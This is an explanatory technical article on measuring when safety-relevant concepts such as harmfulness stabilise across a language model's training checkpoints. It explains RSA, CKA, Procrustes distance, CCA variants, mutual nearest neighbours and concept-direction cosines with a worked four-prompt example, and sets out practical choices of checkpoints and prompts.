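# Using representational similarity to track when safety-relevant concepts stabilise during training

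## What it means for a concept to stabilise during training

A large language model learns by adjusting billions of numerical weights over weeks of training, and its developers save copies of those weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can run the same texts through a series of checkpoints and compare the model's internal activity to follow how it comes to handle a concept such as harmfulness, honesty or sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). The concept has stabilised if, after some point, the comparison shows no change larger than measurement noise. What has stopped changing depends on what the researchers measured, and different measurements on the same training run can give very different dates.

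One way to make the comparison is to use a representational similarity measure, which gives a number for how similar a model's internal activity is at two checkpoints when it processes the same set of texts. The best known are representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance. Most published work that tracks safety concepts uses simpler tools, the probes and concept directions explained below. Most of what is known about how RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance behave comes from research on other subjects.

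Developers want to know when a concept stabilises so they can tell how long changes to the training data or method can still shape it, and from which checkpoint onward tests provide evidence about the finished model. Auditors want to know because a probe built on one checkpoint is good evidence about a later one only if the concept has not changed in between.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

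A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to EleutherAI's model card *pythia 6.9b*. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that most studies record. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, or readout, turns the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

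Suppose someone feeds 500 prompts to one checkpoint and keeps the layer 15 vector for each prompt's last token. These vectors form a matrix with 500 rows, which is the representation of those prompts at that layer and checkpoint. All the comparisons that follow are between such matrices or quantities computed from them.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of models, which went through the usual stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Midtraining continues this on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long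 documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training as an assistant.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Pretraining uses far more tokens than all these stages combined, but each stage abruptly changes the data or the objective, so a concept that was stable through the last trillion tokens of pretraining can change again during SFT.

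### Giving a concept a direction

Take two prompts: "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" and "How do I replace the lock on my own front door?" At a chosen layer each produces an activation vector. Subtracting the second from the first gives a vector that points from harmless to harmful, but also from replacing to picking and from one's own door to the neighbour's. Averaging over many prompts removes most of these accidents. The concept direction is therefore a difference of class means,

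d = mean activation of the harmful prompts − mean activation of the harmless prompts,

computed separately at each checkpoint. Maruyama and Pace, who followed harmfulness through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, used 1,000 prompts for each category of harm and a matching number of harmless ones. Averaging does not help against a difference that runs through the whole set. If the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the direction also picks up how the two datasets differ in style.

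A probe is a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations. It multiplies each value in the activation vector by a weight and sums the products, giving one score per prompt. The weights can come from logistic regression fitted to labelled examples, or they can be the concept direction itself, as in Maruyama and Pace's work. If the probe works, the lock-picking question scores higher than the lock-replacing one.

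AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. With 150 test prompts of each kind there are 22,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the harmful prompt scores higher in 20,250 of them. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it cannot rise further once the two groups no longer overlap, even if they keep moving apart during training.

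Steering uses the direction to change what the model does. While the model writes its answer, the experimenter adds a multiple of d to the residual stream. Activations grow and shrink a good deal over pretraining, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scale the push to the average length of the activations at that layer:

h ← h + c · μ · d / ‖d‖.

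Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation length, and c is the strength of the push, so c = 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation. In a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, pushing activations along the harmful direction while the model processes the lock-replacing question should make a refusal more likely.

### Five things that can stabilise

"The concept has stabilised" can refer to any of the events in this table.

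| Event | What has to hold | Test with the lock prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A probe fitted at the checkpoint can read the concept | It ranks unseen harmful prompts above harmless ones |
| Geometric stability | The direction, or the pattern of distances between prompts, has stopped changing | Compare it with the same quantity at neighbouring and final checkpoints |
| Transfer | A direction or probe from one checkpoint works at later ones | Fit it at step 10,000, then apply it unchanged at step 100,000 |
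| Causal use | The output depends on the direction | Add or remove it and see whether the answer changes |
| Behaviour | Outputs reflect the concept with no intervention | The model declines to explain lock-picking and helps with the replacement |

For each concept, one can date either the onset, meaning the first checkpoint that passes a stated test, or the later point after which the result holds steady. The choice of test can change the findings. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) timed 91 simple tasks in models from four families. The tasks emerged in a similar order across the models when emergence meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but not when it meant reaching a given share of each model's own best score.

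### Why the dates differ

One reason a concept can be decodable before it shows in behaviour is that the readout is still learning. A token's logit is the product of the final activation h and that token's row w in the readout, so between two checkpoints it changes by Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw. The activation may already contain the answer while w does not yet point the right way. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, observed this in Pythia-6.9B when testing the choice between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. By step 512 of 143,000, a probe was close to perfect, but the model's own preference was still at chance. They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The output caught up with the probe by step 2,048 when the readout had a quarter of the normal learning rate, and by step 1,024 in the other runs. They ran each setting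 only once, on a 31-million-parameter model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The lag also occurs early in training, so it cannot explain a gap that persists halfway through.

For harmfulness, another, simpler reason is that models mostly learn to refuse during post-training. A base model has had little or no such training, so it may answer the lock-picking question even if its activations clearly separate the two prompts.

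A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even when the model's output scores contain the same information as the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It answers A every time because A always has the higher score. A probe on the activations can be right on every one of the model's errors, but the right answer can also be read from B's score alone.

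Decodability is even weaker evidence of causal use. A probe finds the direction that best predicts the labels, but later layers may not use that direction. The usual check, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces to Yanai Elazar and colleagues, is to remove the decoded direction and measure how far performance falls. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered along the direction instead, testing six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, starting at step 1,000. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every checkpoint. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction, and in four of the other five it moved the output the wrong way. The tasks were template exercises with no safety content, and the study had no untrained model to compare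 the probe scores with. That baseline matters because Maruyama and Pace got near-perfect AUROC for harmfulness from an untrained network.

Ravulapalli and Chadha, also working on Pythia, got a different steering result from Xun. Their task was to recall which of several items in the prompt went with which name. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, steering towards the answer decoded by a probe repaired 2% of errors at the start of training and 67% at the end. Their steering vector was half as long as the activation itself, while Xun's standard vector had a length of one unit. This difference in strength is the most obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because Xun found no response at any strength tried and the tasks also differ. The rise from 2% to 67% also does not clearly show when the representation began to affect the output. At step 8,000, steering repaired 56 of 298 errors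 when the probe chose the target, but 239 when the experimenters supplied the correct answer. Steering could therefore already change the output at that step, but the probe often chose the wrong target.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, broke activations from seven models into components and looked for small sets that could reconstruct the activations or preserve the model's predictions. Reconstructing the activations took 73% of the available components (the median across models). Preserving the predictions took only 6.6%, and those components reproduced the activations hardly better than the average activation would. A representational similarity measure computed on whole activations therefore gives most of its weight to variation that barely affects the output, so it can register large changes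 that don't matter and miss small ones that do. The problem also affects individual probes. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to the directions with the strongest downstream effect made them much better for steering and lowered their accuracy only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Either geometric stability or transfer can occur without the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for traits such as sycophancy that could steer the finished chat model long before the directions settled, when their cosine with the final pretraining direction was only about 0.3. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction; unrelated directions in a space this large have a cosine near 0.) Stability without transfer occurs if training rotates the whole space. For example, harmful and harmless prompts might differ along the horizontal axis at one checkpoint and along the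 vertical axis at the next, with every distance between prompts unchanged. RSA would then show perfect stability, and a probe refitted at the new checkpoint would do as well as before, but a frozen probe, fitted at the first checkpoint and reused at the second, would fail completely. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested both kinds of probe on post-training checkpoints and found that their results did not change in the same way.

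A model can show a behaviour when prompted before steering can produce it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this for anger in Crystal, a model from the open-model project LLM360. Steering towards anger began to work at about 68% of training, well after prompting could produce angry text. Every checkpoint was first lightly fine-tuned on dialogue, so the 68% figure applies to the fine-tuned copies rather than the original checkpoints.

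### Which models allow such work

All of this requires weights from many points in one training run, and few developers publish them. EleutherAI's Pythia suite is the most regular, with 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. However, in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) found that the main weight files for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model were the same at every step. Comparing those files would show perfect similarity throughout, as if every concept had stabilised before training began. The version described as trained on deduplicated data has distinct checkpoints, but Li's experiments suggest that it was trained on the ordinary data. EleutherAI has been repairing the files, and Xun recommends checking a hash of every checkpoint before use.

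Olmo 3 comes with its training data and all its intermediate checkpoints, including those from post-training. Its predecessor OLMo-2 and LLM360's Amber and Crystal also have enough checkpoints for Liu and colleagues to sample about 20 from each. The first public checkpoint of the Swiss multilingual model Apertus falls 1.4% of the way through pretraining, by which point Pythia's readout had already finished its main reorganisation. For its successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists major intermediate checkpoints and a separate repository for each post-training stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints of a 16-billion-parameter model from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

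Outsiders can study the activations of the final model when its weights are open, as with Qwen 3, but they can't see the checkpoints from earlier in training. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, even the base model isn't public. With closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, outsiders have neither activations nor checkpoints. They can only send prompts and record answers, so they can observe behaviour in released versions but none of the other four events. Xun, Liu and the others worked on models of at most 13 billion parameters, and only the companies can check whether the same gaps appear in their largest models.

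## How RSA, CKA, Procrustes and direction cosines are computed

Comparing two checkpoints requires two matrices of activations, recorded at the same layer for the same n prompts. X comes from the earlier checkpoint and Y from the later one. Each matrix has n rows, one per prompt, and p columns, one for each number in the activation vector. Most of the measures below reduce X and Y to a single score. Most also need centred columns, so the first step is to subtract each column's mean over the prompts from that column.

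The formulas are easiest to follow on an example small enough to check by hand. This one uses four prompts on two topics, locks (t = +1) and prescriptions (t = −1). Each prompt is either harmful (h = +1) or harmless (h = −1), and its activation vector has two numbers.

| Prompt | t | h | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door? | +1 | +1 | (10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
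| How do I replace the lock on my own front door? | +1 | −1 | (10, −1) | (1, 10) |
| How do I forge a prescription? | −1 | +1 | (−10, 1) | (−1, −10) |
| How do I renew a prescription? | −1 | −1 | (−10, −1) | (1, −10) |

At the earlier checkpoint the activations are (10t, h), so the topic moves them ten times as far as harm does. Real prompts also differ in subject, length and style, and a safety concept may account for only a little of the variation between them. The later checkpoint differs only by a 90-degree rotation of the whole space, which takes each (x, y) to (−y, x).

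### RSA

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare systems such as a brain region and a computer model. Comparing activity patterns directly would require them to decide which voxel or neuron corresponds to which unit of the model. The review *Representational geometry* explains that RSA avoids this problem by using the dissimilarities between stimuli within each system. Two checkpoints of one model have matching columns, but the same column may carry different information at each. In the example, the second column holds harm at the earlier checkpoint and topic at the later one.

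The first step is to measure the distance between every pair of prompts at one checkpoint and enter it in an RDM. In its basic form, according to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, this is a square, symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal. Because of the symmetry, only the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal matter: six for four prompts, 124,750 for 500. One then does the same at the other checkpoint and correlates the two lists:

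RSA(X, Y) = corr(entries below the diagonal of RDM(X), entries below the diagonal of RDM(Y)).

In the example, prompts that differ only in harm are 2 apart, prompts that differ only in topic are 20 apart, and prompts that differ in both are √404, or about 20.1, apart. A rotation changes none of these distances, so both lists are the same and RSA is 1.

RSA requires choosing a distance to fill the tables and a correlation to compare them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original version filled the tables using the Pearson correlation between activation vectors and compared them using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on ranks. The survey also points out that the choice of distance determines which changes RSA ignores. Euclidean and cosine distances stay the same when the space rotates. A distance based on Pearson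 correlation generally does not, because it subtracts from each activation vector the mean of its p entries, which depends on the axes. Results described only as "RSA" are therefore hard to compare.

### Linear CKA

CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. The similarity between two prompts is the dot product of their centred activation vectors, and the tables of all such products are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the size of each table:

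CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is read as one long vector, and it runs from 0 to 1. The two forms give the same value, but the first uses n by n tables and the second uses p by p tables, so with 500 prompts and 4,096 columns the first takes much less computation.

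In the example, XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. YᵀX has 400 and −4 off its diagonal. The numerator and denominator both equal 400² + 4² = 160,016, so CKA is 1.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought CKA into the study of neural networks, also wrote it in a form that shows what it gives weight to. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K, and vⱼ and μⱼ those of L. Then

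CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

Each eigenvector is a pattern over the prompts, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance it explains. A match between two patterns counts in proportion to the product of their eigenvalues. In the example, the topic pattern has an eigenvalue of 400 and the harm pattern has an eigenvalue of 4, so topic contributes 160,000 to the numerator and harm contributes 16.

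RSA and CKA are closely related. The centred dot products can be computed from the squared distances, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a result by Diedrichsen and colleagues that linear CKA is equivalent, under certain conditions, to RSA on "whitened" RDMs. Whitening corrects for the dependence between distances that share a prompt.

The name "CKA" also doesn't fully specify a calculation. The general version replaces the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel. A common choice is the radial basis function, which falls off with distance at a rate the user sets. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from this and the linear version in most experiments. But the numerator, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), also has several estimators, some of which correct for bias in small samples. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework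 for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed 12 names to distinguish the variants of CKA in five code repositories. These variants gave widely different scores on the same pair of synthetic datasets. The scores were not rescaled versions of one another, so no conversion table would make old results comparable.

### The CCA measures that came before

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as an alternative to measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the prompts. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the mean of the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, or the mean of their squares.

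Because the weights are free, CCA ignores any invertible linear map of the activations, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. It would treat (10t, h) and (t, 10h) as identical. One argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer could undo them by adjusting its own weights. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores them gives the same score to every representation whose rank equals the number of inputs. With 500 prompts and the 4,096 columns of Pythia-6.9B, plain CCA would normally return a perfect score for any two checkpoints, including an untrained one and the final one.

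*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of two variants that try to keep CCA from counting unimportant directions. The method first reduces each matrix to the principal components that explain 99% of its variance, then runs CCA and averages the correlations. In the four-prompt example, topic alone explains 400/404 of the variance, or 99.01%, so the reduction would discard harm altogether. The paper is also an early example of tracking representations during training. It compared each layer of image classifiers during training with that layer's final state, and found that layers near the input broadly settled first.

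Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations with the final state were still changing after a network's performance had levelled off. They took the 100 CCA directions that had settled most by the middle of training and the 100 that had settled least, and followed both sets. The settled directions stayed stable and the others kept drifting, in image classifiers and in small recurrent language models. They concluded that the drifting part was probably noise that a plain average should not count equally. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore gives each correlation the weight

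αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|,

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found, as a list of values over the prompts, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two checkpoints can change the score. They also depend on the individual columns, so rotating X can change it too.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1%, and SVCCA between 10% and 15%, depending on the averaging method. The gap was much smaller on transformers, the architecture behind language models, where every measure they tried did reasonably well. Because the test compared separately trained networks, it gives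 only indirect support for using CKA on two checkpoints of one run.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the activations themselves after turning one set to fit the other. It asks for the orthogonal matrix Q, a rotation that may include a reflection, that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

and only the last term depends on Q. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best choice is Q = UVᵀ, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values. That sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖XᵀY‖∗, so

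d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗).

In the example, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 404 and the singular values are 400 and 4. The distance is √(404 + 404 − 808) = 0.

The Procrustes distance grows as activation vectors get longer, which happens during pretraining. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, therefore centre each matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm before computing the distance. They report the squared distance, which then lies between 0 and 2.

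The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes distance uses their unsquared sum, the nuclear norm. In the example, harm contributes 4 of the 404 in the nuclear norm, about 1%, but only 0.01% of the CKA numerator. Weak directions therefore affect Procrustes distance more than CKA, but the effect is still small.

Procrustes distance is also convenient for a series of checkpoints because it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from step 1,000 to step 3,000 is never more than the distance from 1,000 to 2,000 plus the distance from 2,000 to 3,000. The arccosine of CKA also obeys this inequality, but 1 − CKA can violate it.

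### Mutual nearest neighbours

A looser comparison asks only whether each prompt keeps the same close neighbours. For every prompt, one finds the k nearest prompts at each checkpoint, counts how many appear in both lists, divides by k and averages:

mNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k,

where Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the two lists for prompt i. A score of 1 means that all the lists agree and 0 that none overlap. The choice of k matters a great deal. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out, the score approaches 1 automatically as k approaches the size of the whole set.

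*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which examines whether different models converge on the same representation, adopted this measure after CKA had shown only a weak trend. CKA depends on the similarity between every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, and the paper argues that such pairs may not matter. It also defines a hybrid, CKNNA, which restricts the sums in CKA to pairs that are near neighbours in both representations.

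In the four-prompt example with k = 1, each prompt's nearest neighbour is the other prompt on its topic, before and after the rotation, so the score is 1 but reflects only topic. Good contrast sets pair prompts that share a subject but differ in harm, so with a small k the score may not reflect the concept at all.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks these scores by strictness. Linear CKA is 1 if the squared distances between prompts at two checkpoints agree up to a common factor. RSA with Spearman correlation only needs the order of the distances to agree to reach 1, and mutual nearest neighbours only needs the lists of neighbours to agree. Perfect agreement on a stricter score implies perfect agreement on the looser ones, but not the reverse. For example, if training stretches large distances more than small ones but keeps their order, every neighbour list stays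 the same, but CKA can fall.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations have similarity scores above zero, by an amount that depends on the measure. Every raw RSA, CKA, Procrustes or direction-cosine score therefore needs a chance baseline.

### The cosine between concept directions

The other common approach is to compare the concept directions themselves. If d₁ is the harm direction at the earlier checkpoint and d₂ the one at the later checkpoint, the comparison is

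cos(d₁, d₂) = d₁ · d₂ / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖).

Unlike the measures above, the direction cosine concerns the concept alone, but it compares coordinates without first aligning the two representations. In the example, the earlier harm direction is (0, 2) and the later one is (−2, 0). Their cosine is 0, although CKA and RSA are 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. The topic direction moves from (20, 0) to (0, 20), which also gives a cosine of 0. A frozen harm probe, which uses the second coordinate, would now measure the topic.

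A low cosine can mean that the model has changed how it represents harm relative to everything else in the layer, or that the whole space has rotated, including the harm direction, which changes only the coordinates. The early trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found could steer the finished model despite their low cosine with the final ones. This makes a complete rotation unlikely in that case, but the cosine alone could not have ruled it out.

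To separate the two explanations, one can align the checkpoints before comparing directions:

1. Run a broad set of texts, different from the ones that define the concept, through both checkpoints. Record the same layer and centre both matrices to get X and Y.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ and set Q = UVᵀ, the Procrustes rotation.
3. Turn the earlier direction with it, as d₁Q, and take the cosine between d₁Q and d₂.
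4. Report the original cosine and the Procrustes distance alongside the aligned cosine.

In the example, Q turns (0, 2) into (−2, 0) and the cosine rises from 0 to 1. With only four prompts, the example has to use the same ones for both purposes. If the aligned cosine stays low in a real comparison, a shared rotation doesn't explain the difference between the directions. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar measure, aligned cosine similarity, which researchers have used to follow how individual word vectors change over time. It takes the cosine for each input after the rotation, whereas the procedure above applies the rotation to a concept direction.

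The texts in step 1 need to be separate from the concept prompts, because a rotation fitted to those prompts can line up the two concept directions by construction. Step 1 also needs enough activation vectors. After centring, 500 vectors span at most 499 of 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation of the other 3,597 is undetermined, and any part of d₁ that lies in them is rotated arbitrarily. Recording activations at many tokens in each text is an easy way to get more vectors than dimensions. Alternatively, one can keep only the leading principal components, but this may discard the concept, as SVCCA did above.

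### What each measure ignores

The table lists the changes that do not affect each score. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so it can make the harm direction a hundred times stronger relative to the topic direction.

| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Question about two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
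| RSA with Euclidean or cosine distance | Yes | Yes | No | Do the prompts keep the same pattern of distances? |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Do the prompts keep the same similarities, with strong directions counting most? |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalisation | No | How far apart are the activations after the best rotation? |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can a linear readout extract the same information, however faint? |
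| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same components | The same, within the strongest components |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | The same, with more weight on what dominates the first checkpoint |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | Does each prompt keep the same closest prompts? |
| Cosine between concept directions | No | Yes | No | Does the concept point the same way in the original coordinates? |
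| Cosine after alignment | Yes, if the texts determine the rotation | Yes | No | Has the concept moved relative to the rest of the space? |

### What CKA and CCA imply about probes

Whole-space measures and probes may look like unrelated tools, but Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved an exact connection. They start with a decoding task: a target z with one number per prompt, such as +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. At the earlier checkpoint, they choose the readout weights w that maximise

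(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term is larger when the outputs Xw agree with the target z, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix G. The solution is w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz. Solving the same problem at the later checkpoint gives weights v. The decoding similarity for this task is the dot product of the two lists of outputs, Xw and Yv.

The decoding similarity is then averaged over many tasks with random targets, whose entries are uncorrelated across prompts and have equal variance. If G penalises large weights equally in all directions (G = bI, where b is a constant), this average, normalised to run from 0 to 1, is exactly linear CKA. If G is the covariance matrix of the activations, which penalises large outputs instead, the result is CCA's mean squared correlation. A high CKA therefore means that the best linear readouts at the two checkpoints give similar outputs, on average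 over these tasks.

With CKA's penalty and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Xᵀz is the sum of the harmful activations minus the sum of the harmless ones. The optimal readout for harm is therefore w = d/(2b), which is the concept direction d up to scale.

Averaging is a problem because almost all random targets correspond to no concept that anyone would name, and "harmful or harmless" is only one task among them. The tasks also contribute unequally to CKA, since those that follow strong directions produce larger outputs. In the four-prompt example, the topic task contributes 160,000 of the numerator's 160,016.

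Suppose the later checkpoint had lost the harm direction instead of rotating it, and its activations were (10t, th). The second number would be positive for picking a lock and renewing a prescription, and negative for the other two prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts would then have the same mean activation, so no linear probe could separate them. Linear CKA would still be 0.9999, and the squared Procrustes distance would be only 0.02 on its scale from 0 to 2. CCA would drop to 0.5 because it gives topic and harm equal weight.

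Harvey and colleagues also showed that, after suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the readouts' outputs. The reverse holds only if the two similarity tables differ along few dimensions. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test, but the guarantee again applies to an average over tasks.

For a single concept, it is better to skip the averaging and compute the decoding similarity for one fixed target. Harvey and colleagues suggest this may be useful when researchers have a specific hypothesis. For harm, it means fitting a probe at each of two checkpoints, scoring the same prompts with both probes and comparing the scores. The scores are identical in the rotated example, and the decoding similarity is 0 in the example where harm disappeared. Like CKA, this comparison is unaffected by rotation, but it measures only harm. Neither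 probe should be fitted on the scored prompts, because with thousands of columns and a few hundred prompts, two probes can agree on their training labels whatever the model has learned. The proofs cover only linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers such as logistic regression to future work.

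## Choosing checkpoints, prompts, layers and a stabilisation rule

Even with the same similarity measure and training run, the estimated point at which a concept stabilises can vary greatly depending on the checkpoints, prompts, layer and reference. This section covers these choices roughly in the order a researcher has to make them. It is best to write them all down before computing any scores.

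### Which checkpoints to load

Models tend to change fastest early in training, so most studies space checkpoints closely at the start and more widely later. He and colleagues took 32 checkpoints from each Pythia run: 20 before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between 47,000 and 143,000. For Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used steps that double from 1,000 to 1,024,000, and then several checkpoints within the last 4,000 steps. Doubling covers a long run with few checkpoints, but it makes late events hard to date precisely. If a concept fails its test at step 256,000 and passes at 512,000, its onset could be anywhere in between.

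Locating an early onset requires closely spaced early checkpoints. OLMo-2 1B has a separate early-training release, from which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. Closer spacing doesn't help if the onset comes before the first public checkpoint. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out the BLOOM models because their checkpoints probably begin after the change it was studying.

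Comparisons between models should match checkpoints by training tokens rather than steps, because a step can cover different amounts of text. According to *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), the OLMo-2 models reach 42 billion tokens at step 20,000 for the 1B model, 10,000 for the 7B and 5,000 for the 13B.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises during a warm-up at the start of training, so activations may change faster or slower for reasons unrelated to any concept. Pythia's warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, so *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) used no Pythia checkpoint before step 2,000.

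### Letting the activations pick the checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used similarity to choose which checkpoints to study closely. They examined subject–verb agreement in 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each model they plotted accuracy over training and the average cosine similarity between middle-layer activations at every pair of checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the activations changed over the same period. They kept the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and at the end of training (286 billion). In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

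A low cosine shows that activations differ, but not what changed. To find out, Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders, networks that reconstruct the activations of two or three checkpoints from one shared list of features. Roughly 90 to 230 of the 16,384 features were active on a typical token. Each checkpoint has its own direction for every feature, so a feature can change direction between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens and still count as the same feature, whereas a plain cosine between directions would treat that as a change in the concept.

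They then estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb, and divided the effect among the checkpoints:

RelIE of a feature at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared.

One feature that detects prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Almost all its influence on agreement came late in training, although accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens. Other features, many of them detectors for particular word fragments, faded. A single similarity score for the whole layer can't distinguish a feature that appears from one that disappears.

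The study covers grammar rather than safety, and people had to judge what each feature meant. The rebuilt activations also lose information. Using them in place of the originals raised the final Pythia model's prediction loss by 0.54 in the three-checkpoint version. Bayazit and colleagues warn that the conclusions depend on which checkpoints they selected. In a study of harmfulness, selecting checkpoints with general text and keeping the harm prompts for the measurement would be safer.

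### Prompts and matched controls

The prompts must stay the same at every checkpoint, and they strongly affect the score. *PRISM* (2026) used linear CKA to compare models before and after midtraining, with 200 prompts of each type. At the last layer of one model, CKA was about 0.63 on mathematics questions and 0.89 on Wikipedia text, for the same change in weights. A score computed on general text may therefore miss a change that affects only harmful requests.

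Each harmful prompt needs a harmless partner with the same topic, length and format, like the two lock questions, because otherwise the measurement can reflect wording instead of harm. Running the same steps on a topic contrast, such as locks against prescriptions, also helps. If the topic direction stabilises at the same checkpoint as the harm direction, the timing probably reflects the whole layer stabilising and is weak evidence about harm in particular.

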